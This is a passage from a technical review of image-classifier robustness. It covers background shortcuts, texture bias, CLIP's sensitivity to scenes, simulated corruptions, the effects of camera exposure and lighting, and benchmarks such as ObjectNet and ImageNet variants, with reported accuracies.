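The two baselines for ordinary training differ by 11 points, so comparing the size of the gains makes little sense. The final scores of 91.4% and 92.9% are nearly the same, since the 1.5-point gap is not much larger than the statistical error of 1.1 points that Sagawa and colleagues give for their own result. The practical difference is that last-layer retraining needs group labels, which record the background as well as the bird, only for the validation set. According to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), the validation set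 has 1,199 images and the training set has 4,795.

Either way, somebody has to know which shortcut to look for, though an approximate idea can be enough. On a collection of celebrity faces where hair colour was correlated with sex, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% of ordinary training. The makeup of the rare groups must also stay the same. When the mix of species within the rare groups of Waterbirds changed, most of the methods tested in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining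 on medical images and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

### A cat with elephant skin

A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself, such as its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which redraws one image with the fine patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with the shape of one object and the texture of a different one. In their best-known example, ResNet-50 classified a cat with the skin of an elephant as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%.

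People in the laboratory saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for three other convolutional networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the share of answers that matched the shape rose to 81%. The new network was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though less accurate on blurred ones. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

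It is less clear what the shape score measures. One network, which was trained on both painted and ordinary images and then given a final round on ordinary ones, beat the standard ResNet-50 on both ordinary and distorted photographs. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues measured its shape score at 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's 21.4%. They also raised the standard network's score to 34.0% by retraining only its last layer on the painted images. A low score can therefore mean that a network has learned shapes but gives them little weight.

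The test images also have problems. Style transfer covers the whole picture, so elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of standard networks about as much as training on stylised images had. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the images are hard to recognise at all. Convolutional networks choosing among all their categories named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The shape score doesn't reflect this because it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

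Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images, each testing either shape or texture, from categories that people recognise easily. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. They still do better on texture, but by much less than the original ratio suggests.

Some later training methods shift the balance further towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which model the images themselves, with or without their labels, tend to rely more on shape. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), using language to guide training has a similar effect.

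Paying more attention to shape does not always improve a classifier, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Texture can show that a cat-shaped object with an elephant's skin is not a live cat, but training on painted textures teaches a network to ignore that clue.

### CLIP and later models on unusual backgrounds

CLIP still relied on backgrounds when tested on Waterbirds, even though it had learned from captioned web images instead of a fixed list of categories. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. This CLIP model had not trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the association from its web images. Another version of CLIP, tested in *Birds of a Feather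 Flock Together* (2026), had an accuracy of 75.3% on average and 47.2% in the worst group.

As with ResNet-50, CLIP's embedding seems to contain much of the missing information. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) describes a correction that raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 32.3 points across several versions of CLIP, without changing the model's weights.

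Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that most such tests target the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers, which may make CLIP look more robust than it is. Their CounterAnimal collection contains real photographs of animals in common and unusual surroundings. CLIP models did clearly worse in the unusual ones, while classifiers trained on ImageNet did only slightly worse, and Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's training method offers no extra protection. But they had sorted the photographs by how well CLIP did on them, so their comparison is biased against CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) used a different test and found CLIP more robust to misleading cues than linear classifiers, which compute each score as a weighted sum. Both papers report that larger models do better.

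The background probably does not explain the CounterAnimal results either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their surroundings, and for some CLIP models the accuracy gap between photographs with common and unusual surroundings hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) located the parts of each image that had driven CLIP's answer. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common surroundings and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. The background drove only 6.2% of the errors in the first set and 7.3% in the second, which accounts for roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may miss cases in which background and animal influenced the answer together,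 but these seem unlikely to account for the rest of the difference.

Agarwal and colleagues then used an image editing model to put objects from 33 categories into 20 kinds of scene, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP lost 23.8 points on average over the 33,000 images. It lost almost nothing on some categories and more than 50 points on others, so the average is a poor estimate of the loss for any particular object.

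Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ran the largest and most recent of these experiments. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet categories onto 260 backgrounds and tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 images. They used the weights of ten trained classifiers to rank the pairings by how much the pasted object's category differed from that of the background's original object. Every model, including the one CLIP model, became less accurate as this difference grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar pairings. On a minority of backgrounds, however, less similar objects were easier to recognise. These backgrounds were more often human surroundings than natural ones, and Bersch and colleagues do not know why.

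They also looked inside a vision transformer. In some misclassified images, many individual patches indicated the right object, but the model's summary of the whole image did not. The right category was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes promoted the runner-up, depending on how tightly its patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the rule was chosen using the same images. Most of the decline in accuracy with growing mismatch came instead from images in which few patches indicated the right object.

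There is less controlled evidence on multimodal language models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from real questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly because of misleading cues. It identified 124 kinds of cue and added ten synthetic images for each, making 1,364 multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models got 37.1% right, which shows that different models share the same weaknesses. This figure does not estimate how often models fail in general, because the questions began as known failures. Training on similar examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, even on kinds of cue that the model had not seen. These results predate the models of 2026, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still counts links between objects and backgrounds among the important causes of failure in multimodal models.

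### When the background is good evidence

Removing the background takes away information that helps identify the object. People use this context too, and Xiao and colleagues point out that it may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. In about 35% of the ImageNet-9 test images, their classifier was right on the original photograph but wrong when the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those failures must be due to the pasting, so the share caused by losing the original background is probably lower. Bersch and colleagues found that models scored 12 to 16 points lower when objects were shown on plain black, white or noise than on the original photographs.

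Log odds can help determine when relying on the background is a mistake. A sharp view of a whole cat might identify it correctly 99% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 4.60. This outweighs a background with log odds of 2.94, so a classifier that fails to recognise the cat because it is on an ice rink has weighted its evidence badly. A grey blur at dusk might identify the animal correctly only 60% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 0.41. In that case the classifier should follow the background, although it will sometimes be wrong as a result.

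The weights also have to fit the place where the classifier is used. In the example with the feet, following the background is the better policy as long as the background matches the bird more than 90% of the time. A survey camera that stays at the same lake may well meet that condition. If the camera moves to a harbour where gulls sit on roofs, the same classifier makes errors by following the background. Rare cases may also matter more than their number suggests, which is the reason for reporting accuracy on the worst group.

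The usual link between background and animal offers no protection against someone trying to fool the system, because a person who holds a toy cat up to a pet door can choose the background. In that case, the search that succeeded with 87.5% of objects is more relevant than the average drop of 6 to 14 points.

### What cut-and-paste images leave out

A bird pasted onto a new background keeps the lighting and sharpness of its original photograph and casts no shadow, so models may react to these flaws instead of the change of scene. *SpurLens* (2025) found accuracies between 64% and 96% for a Qwen model on Waterbirds, and warns that multimodal language models may fail on this dataset because the images look artificial.

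Bersch and colleagues checked most thoroughly for other possible causes of the decline. The average decline was 14.5 points, but it fell to 9.9 after they accounted for the size and position of the objects and the difficulty of each background and cutout. Also accounting for visible jumps in brightness and colour along the edges changed almost nothing. They could not rule out that some pairs of object and background clash visually, for example when an object lit by bright sun is placed in a dim hall.

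*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) left the object in place and added random noise only to the background. On photographs of loggerhead turtles, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1% for ResNet-50 and from 84.6% to 30.8% for a CLIP model. This method avoids the edges created by pasting an object onto a new background, but it adds noise that real scenes do not contain.

Cut-and-paste tests change only the background, but a real duck on land also shows its feet, stands differently from a duck on water, and may be closer to the camera. The designers of these tests also choose how often each combination of object and background appears. Half of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds test set are in a forest, which is not true of the waterbirds at any real lake, so a classifier's scores on the test are not its error rates in any real place. Estimating real error rates requires photographs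 from real settings, such as ObjectNet's photographs of household objects or wildlife-camera photographs of animals.

Waterbirds also contains only live birds, so even 92.9% accuracy on the worst group does not show that a classifier can tell a live duck from a wooden decoy.

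## Experiments that change only the light or the camera

Unlike a change of background, a change of light or camera can remove details of the object itself that no later processing brings back.

### From the lamp to the pixel

The light that a matte surface sends towards a camera depends on the illumination and on the surface's albedo, or reflectance. The exposure determines how much of this light the sensor collects. A longer shutter time collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture also collects more, but it keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. Each pixel turns the light into electrons and can hold only a limited number of them:

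$$N = \min\left(N_{\max},\; k\,\frac{E\,\rho\,t}{F^2}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the illumination, $\rho$ the reflectance, $t$ the shutter time and $F$ the f-number, which is larger for a smaller aperture. The constant $k$ depends on the lens and the sensor, and $N_{\max}$ is the pixel's capacity. The ISO setting controls how much the camera then amplifies the signal. A high ISO brightens a dark image without collecting more light, so it amplifies the noise as well.

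Suppose a camera pixel can hold at most 10,000 electrons. In a photo of a sunlit cat, cream fur would produce 12,000 electrons per pixel and white fur 16,000, but the camera records 10,000 for both, which is called clipping. Halving the image's brightness afterwards gives 5,000 for both, so the boundary between cream and white is still missing. Halving the exposure time before taking the photo would have given 6,000 and 8,000, preserving the boundary.

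In deep shade, a dark stripe of fur produces 4 electrons per pixel on average and a lighter stripe 6. Light arrives at random, so a count of $N$ typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, and the electronics add noise of, say, 3 electrons. The total noise is about 3.6 electrons for the dark stripe and 3.9 for the lighter one, more than the 2-electron difference between the stripes. Multiplying the image by 100 gives a difference of 200 and noise of about 360 to 390, so the stripes are no easier to see. An exposure 100 times as long would give the same difference of 200 with noise of only 20 to 25. Averaging neighbouring pixels can recover a broad stripe from the dark image, but it erases fine detail in the fur.

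The longer exposure would clip all of the sunlit fur, so no single exposure works for the whole cat. Car cameras have the same problem at night, when headlights and an unlit road are in the same frame.

### Simulated corruptions: ImageNet-C

Photographing the same objects under many lights is slow, so researchers often edit existing photographs instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, and digital changes such as lower contrast and JPEG compression. Brightness is grouped with weather because it varies with daylight.

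Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average would give the harder corruptions more influence. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error (CE) and its mean (mCE) are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

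An mCE of 50% means roughly half as many errors as AlexNet, not errors on half of the images. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%. On unedited photographs it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage when the images were degraded.

Newer models have improved on those scores. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a model from Meta that learns from images without labels. With a simple classifier trained on its embeddings, the model scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1, and SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, scored 30.0.

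An mCE also depends on the reference model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the formula to multimodal language models but, on one of its two question sets, divides by the errors of Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 56% to 71% on that set, depending on the type of corruption, but these figures can't be compared with scores based on AlexNet. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that any reference model is arbitrary, because the scale then reflects that model's peculiarities. They instead rank distortions by the drop in people's accuracy. In 11 of their 65 distortion conditions, people did not do clearly better than guessing, so a model's errors there are little evidence of weakness.

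Results also vary widely around the average, depending on the corruption. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a CLIP model correctly classified 55.0% of images with altered brightness, its best result among the 15 corruptions, but only 17.6% with altered contrast and 13.0% with Gaussian noise. An even change of brightness largely preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, while low contrast shrinks them and noise obscures them. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found that their embeddings were generally not robust to changes such as brightness, contrast and compression.

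### Photographs of screens and prints

ImageNet-C alters photographs after they are taken, so it does not test what happens when the camera fails to capture information in the first place. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) physically changed the light and the camera settings. In a room sealed against outside light, they displayed ImageNet pictures on a large screen and photographed it with two ceiling lamps either on or off. The test set of the resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, uses 1,000 pictures from 200 categories. For each picture and lighting state, the camera took 27 photographs with manual settings (three values each for ISO, shutter time and aperture) and five with automatic exposure, for a total of 64,000.

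Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the screen with A4 prints of the same pictures and lit them in six ways with lamps of varying strength on the left and right. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 test photographs. It leaves out the condition with both lamps off, because a print gives off no light and the photographs would be black.

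Across the manual settings, ISO varies by a factor of 64 and shutter time by a factor of 250, and the widest aperture admits about 10 times as much light as the narrowest. The brightest setting therefore brightens a scene about 160,000 times as much as the darkest, and many of the photographs are nearly black or nearly white.

For images shown on a screen, camera settings affected accuracy far more than the lamps did. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 was right on 79.0% of photographs taken with the five best settings and 4.5% of those taken with the five worst. With the lamps off, the figures were 78.5% and 6.2%. Under automatic exposure, switching off the lamps lowered its accuracy from 34.4% to 30.0%. A small effect is unsurprising for a screen, which supplies its own light, but the lamps also made little difference to prints. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports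 that a CLIP model's accuracy on prints under automatic exposure ranged from 34.9% to 39.4% across the six lighting conditions, compared with 87.6% on the original image files. Automatic exposure presumably compensated for most of the change in brightness.

Automatic exposure did much worse than the best manual setting. On the screen, ResNet-50's accuracy was 80.1% with the best single setting and 32.2% with automatic exposure. For the largest DINOv2 model, the figures were 94.2% and 84.3%. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy on the screen was higher with a randomly chosen setting than with automatic exposure (65.6% against 59.8%), but on prints it was lower (21.4% against 34.2%).

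Automatic exposure surprisingly did worse than a random choice from such extreme settings, which suggests that it suited the set-up badly. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) notes that in the automatic photographs of prints, the part showing the picture often looks rather dark. The light meter may be the cause, since a meter that averages over the whole frame darkens a picture with bright surroundings.

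### Training on simulated corruptions

Baek and colleagues gave ResNet-50 further training and found that heavily distorting the training images did not help it handle real changes of light and camera. Adding two distortion methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES, from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the training images with photographs of the screen raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

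This is weak evidence against simulated corruptions. The extra training used only 1,000 original pictures, and the photographs of the screen came from the same room and camera as the test, so part of their benefit may have come from familiarity with that set-up. A different ResNet-50, whose full training had included AugMix and DeepAugment, scored 53.3% under automatic exposure, 21 points more than the standard model. But it had also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so the distortions may not have caused the improvement.

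Simulated corruptions help predict which images a classifier will get wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took images that a classifier had recognised and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right category under 18 simulated conditions. They then checked which ones the classifier got wrong when given photographs of them on a screen or in print. In mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, averaged over 44 classifiers. Ranking the images by the classifier's confidence in the unedited versions found 58% and 36%. In the most extreme print conditions, the ranking based on simulations was barely better than chance.

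### Choosing the camera setting for the classifier

A camera's automatic exposure aims at images that look good to people. Baek and colleagues propose Lens, a method that chooses the setting for the classifier instead. Lens takes photographs $x_p$ of a scene with several settings $p$, runs the classifier on each, and uses the photograph on which the classifier is most confident:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \max_{c}\; P(c \mid x_p)$$

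Here $P(c \mid x_p)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to category $c$. Lens needs no labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.

| Model | Original files | Screen, automatic | Screen, Lens | Print, automatic | Print, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
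| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

Adapting the model was much less effective than using Lens. ResNet-18, a smaller network, scored 39.2% on photographs of the screen taken with automatic camera settings. Lens raised this to 73.8%, while three methods that adapt a network to new images as they arrive lowered it to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On prints, Lens raised accuracy from 13.1% to 34.6%, and the adaptation methods raised it to at most 20.0%.

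However, Lens chose from 27 photographs of each scene, which took 2.41 seconds to capture. With only the 18 quickest settings, which took 0.16 seconds, accuracy stayed at 73.7% on the screen but fell to 25.1% on prints, which need more light.

A single fixed setting can also achieve most of the gain, without choosing a new one for every scene. For ResNet-50 on the screen, the best single setting (80.1%) did slightly better than Lens (78.6%). On prints, one fixed setting for all models and scenes averaged 58.3%, slightly below Lens at 59.8%. The researchers found these fixed settings by looking at the test results, which someone installing a camera cannot do. But in a room where the light hardly changes, a few labelled test photographs might be enough to find a good setting.

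Lens also fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. On prints, the classifier was right on at least one of the 27 photographs for 77.3% of scenes, 17.5 percentage points more than Lens achieved. That gap overstates the possible improvement, because a classifier given 27 attempts will sometimes be right by luck.

Im and colleagues developed a successor, MVP, which relies less on confidence and combines several photographs.

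1. Take photographs with different settings and make 63 cropped or mirrored copies of each.
2. For each photograph, compute the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of its patch embeddings in the first three layers $l$ of a CLIP model, using the copies on which the model is most confident.
3. Compare these with the mean $\mu_{s,l}$ and variance $\sigma_{s,l}^2$ for ordinary ImageNet photographs, and keep the five photographs with the highest score

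$$S = -\frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\left(\lVert \mu_l - \mu_{s,l}\rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2 - \sigma_{s,l}^2\rVert^2\right)$$

4. From the 320 versions of these five photographs, keep the 3% with the least uncertain predictions, and let them vote on the category.

MVP correctly classified 87.9% of scenes on the screen and 67.3% on prints. The best methods that adapted the model to automatic photographs reached 58.2% and 41.7%. Giving these methods extra copies of the photographs with edited brightness and colour usually lowered their accuracy, as one would expect if the photographs had already lost the information. Combining Lens with other methods gave at most 84.9% and 65.2%, about 2 to 3 points below MVP.

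Most of MVP's gain comes from having several photographs. Voting over all 27, without step 3, gave 87.3% on the screen and 66.4% on prints. The selection also benefits because the test pictures come from ImageNet, as do its reference values. With an ordinary CLIP model and reference values from a general web collection, MVP scored 82.5% on the screen, the same as Lens, and 63.9% on prints, 2.7 points above Lens.

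All of these gains come from two set-ups that one research group built. When *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* rebuilt the print experiment with a different camera and lens, Lens no longer outperformed automatic exposure. This may be because the two cameras measure light and process images differently, and the quality of the prints may also have contributed. Until someone repeats the experiment with more cameras, the 26-point average gain on prints is best read as a result for one camera in one room.

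### When a picture of a cat counts as a cat

Every photograph in these two collections shows a picture of an object, and the correct label is always the object's category. Labelling a cat on the screen "cat" therefore counts as correct, as it does on benchmarks that accept renditions. DINOv2-g's score of 84.3% under automatic exposure measures recognition under new conditions, and a model that could not tell a screen from an animal could have scored the same.

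Camera control might make look-alikes harder to detect, though the experiments did not measure this. If glare or moiré lowers the classifier's confidence in "cat", Lens will select a photograph without them. But the embeddings retain some traces of the camera settings. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict these settings for ImageNet-ES photographs from the embeddings of existing models.

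Flat pictures are also imperfect substitutes for solid objects when testing the effects of light. If a lamp moves from a cat's left to its right, the bright and dark sides of the cat's body swap and its shadow moves. On a printed photograph of the cat, the shading and shadows stay as they were photographed, and the lamp mainly changes the overall brightness. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographs of a display may miss how light interacts with real objects.

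A print is also easier to expose. White paper reflects perhaps a few dozen times as much light as black ink, so one exposure can usually capture the whole picture, whereas the sunlit and shaded fur in the earlier example differ by a factor of up to 4,000. Prints also stay still, while a cat walking at half a metre per second moves 12.5 centimetres during the slowest shutter time in these tests, a quarter of a second. Im and colleagues recommend their method for static scenes.

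Photographs of pictures are also blurrier and have a smaller range of colour and brightness than photographs of real objects. This may lower accuracy, so a classifier might do better on the real object in the same light. Measuring these effects requires real objects under controlled lights. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* includes a pilot study of this kind, with objects from three categories.

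## Benchmarks of photographs taken under new conditions

ImageNet consists of pictures that people put online, and people mostly photograph things from the usual angles and in the usual places. Its test images come from the same sources as its training images, so a classifier can score well on them without having seen a chair lying on its back. Several research groups have therefore built test sets of photographs that differ from ImageNet's, in most cases using physical objects.

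### ObjectNet: household objects at odd angles

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. An app told them which object to photograph, such as a teapot, and randomly assigned a room, a rotation and a camera angle. The four rooms, 50 rotations and three angles gave 600 combinations. An animated box on the phone screen showed how to turn the object, then stayed over the camera view so that workers could line the object up with it. They came within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation. For nearly all categories, the app showed no picture of the object, since an example might have led workers to choose similar-looking objects.

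The researchers received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 categories. A typical category has about 160 photographs, so it covers at most about a quarter of the 600 combinations. The objects are all things people can pick up and turn around at home, which excludes beds, people and plants.

In 23% of the submissions, a worker who did not have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. These images were very easy for classifiers, presumably because the screens showed ordinary pictures of upright objects, so Barbu and colleagues removed them. The final collection has categories called "stuffed animal" and "figurine or statue" but no live animals, so it does not test whether a classifier can tell a stuffed cat from a living one.

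The researchers tested six classifiers dating from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 categories that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Newer classifiers did better on both, but the gap did not close. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, correctly classified 29% of the ObjectNet photographs. MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models* gives much higher accuracies, falling from as much as 97% to between 50% and 55%. These are presumably the rates at which the correct category was among the classifier's five best guesses.

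### How much the room, rotation and angle matter

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random rooms, rotations and angles. To measure each effect, they ranked the conditions from best to worst within each category, then averaged across categories. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because ranking noisy scores produces a gap even if the condition has no effect. Take a category with 160 photographs, 40 in each room, and a true accuracy of 29% everywhere. The measured accuracy in each room then varies by chance with a standard deviation of

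$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{40}} \approx 0.072$$

or about 7 points. The best of four such scores beats the worst by about twice that on average, which is nearly 15 points. The expected gap is smaller for categories that are very easy or very hard, so chance probably does not explain all of the measured difference between rooms, but it could explain most of it. Ranking the rooms on one half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid the problem.

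The objects also differ from those in ImageNet. According to MIT CSAIL, many of the photographs come from outside the United States, and some of the ripe oranges are green. The total drop is real, but it is therefore unclear how much each cause contributes to it.

Further training on ObjectNet recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Barbu and colleagues forbid others to train on the collection, but they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on it themselves. Accuracy on the 113 shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per category, and to 50% with 64. MIT CSAIL describes this as a slight improvement, though 21 points is about half of the original loss. On Waterbirds, the same method had recovered most of the lost accuracy. The smaller recovery on ObjectNet suggests that ResNet-152's embedding often lacks the information needed to recognise an object from an unusual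 side.

### Borji's objection: the scenes are cluttered

ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while an ObjectNet photograph may show a whole corner of a kitchen. If the label is "kettle" and the classifier names the toaster next to it, the answer counts as wrong. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) argued that Barbu and colleagues had confused recognising an object with finding it in a scene. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared categories and gave the classifiers only the contents of the boxes.

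Accuracy after cropping was 10 to 15 points higher than the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, which leaves a loss of roughly 25 to 35 points. Compared with Borji's own scores on the whole photographs, the gain was 20 to 30 points. Those scores were lower than the published ones, perhaps because Borji left out a step that averages predictions over several altered copies of each image. Some categories gained far more than others. For example, one classifier recognised 27% of the bananas in whole photographs and 70% after cropping.

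In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the analysis, Borji (2020) estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the best published scores. So clutter accounts for much of the drop but not all of it.

Cropping removes clutter, but it also enlarges the object in the classifier's input. If a classifier shrinks the whole photograph to 224 pixels across, an object that takes up a quarter of the width is only 56 pixels wide, but after cropping it can fill all 224. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra detail. A person also has to draw the box around the object, whereas a pet door or a robot would have to do this itself.

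Some errors come from problems with the labels or photographs. Borji found wrong labels, a printer in light too dim to recognise it, and pet food containers that people can identify only by reading the text on them. Barbu and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 95% from a preliminary test in which seven people said which objects were present in a scene. That is easier than giving the one name that matches the label, so 95% is a rough guide to what a perfect classifier could score.

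### Four variants of ImageNet

The other common benchmarks reuse ImageNet's categories with new images. For ImageNet-V2, researchers repeated the original test set's procedure as closely as they could, but the best classifiers of the time were still about 11 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original ones. ImageNet-A has 200 categories and contains photographs from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, and ImageNet-R consists of renditions such as paintings, toys and sculptures.

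ImageNet-A scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark's photographs were selected from those that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A, while accuracy climbed steeply among stronger ones. A low score may therefore mainly show that a classifier makes the same mistakes as ResNet-50.

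In ImageNet-R, the correct label is the object's category, whether the image shows a real object or a rendition of one. A classifier is correct if it labels a plush or painted dog "dog". This is a fair test of whether a classifier recognises what a picture depicts, but a classifier could score 100% without being able to tell a toy from an animal.

A high score on these benchmarks does not show that a classifier can tell real objects from look-alikes, because the test does not require it to judge whether an object is real. Measuring that ability requires images labelled both by category and by whether the object is real, such as those in RoLA, the collection of real objects and look-alikes that Cohen and colleagues built.

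### Scores since 2019

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of CLIP-style models from Meta. Meta trained the largest on 5.4 billion images paired with text, then on 22 million videos. The table compares two of these models with Google's SigLIP 2 and two of OpenAI's original CLIP models. The scores for the OpenAI models come from *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026). None of the models had further training for these tests.

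| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet (113 categories) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 59.6% | 52.9% | 43.4% | 28.1% | 67.0% | 38.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 64.4% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 44.5% | 73.5% | 44.2% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 62.4% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
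| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

Differences of a few points between papers mean little. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports 63.4% on ImageNet for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model, nearly 4 points higher than the figure in the table.

The largest Perception Encoder is more accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so the gap of 40 to 45 points reported in 2019 has disappeared for models of this kind. The comparison makes ObjectNet accuracy look slightly better than it is, because the reduced ObjectNet has only 113 categories, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many breeds of dog.

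Bolya and colleagues also tested the full set of 313 categories. The largest model's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 79.0%, and the small model's fell further, from 71.9% to 58.3%. The full set offers more wrong answers to choose from, and the added objects may be harder to recognise. Most published ObjectNet scores use the 113 categories, which makes household objects look easier to recognise than they are.

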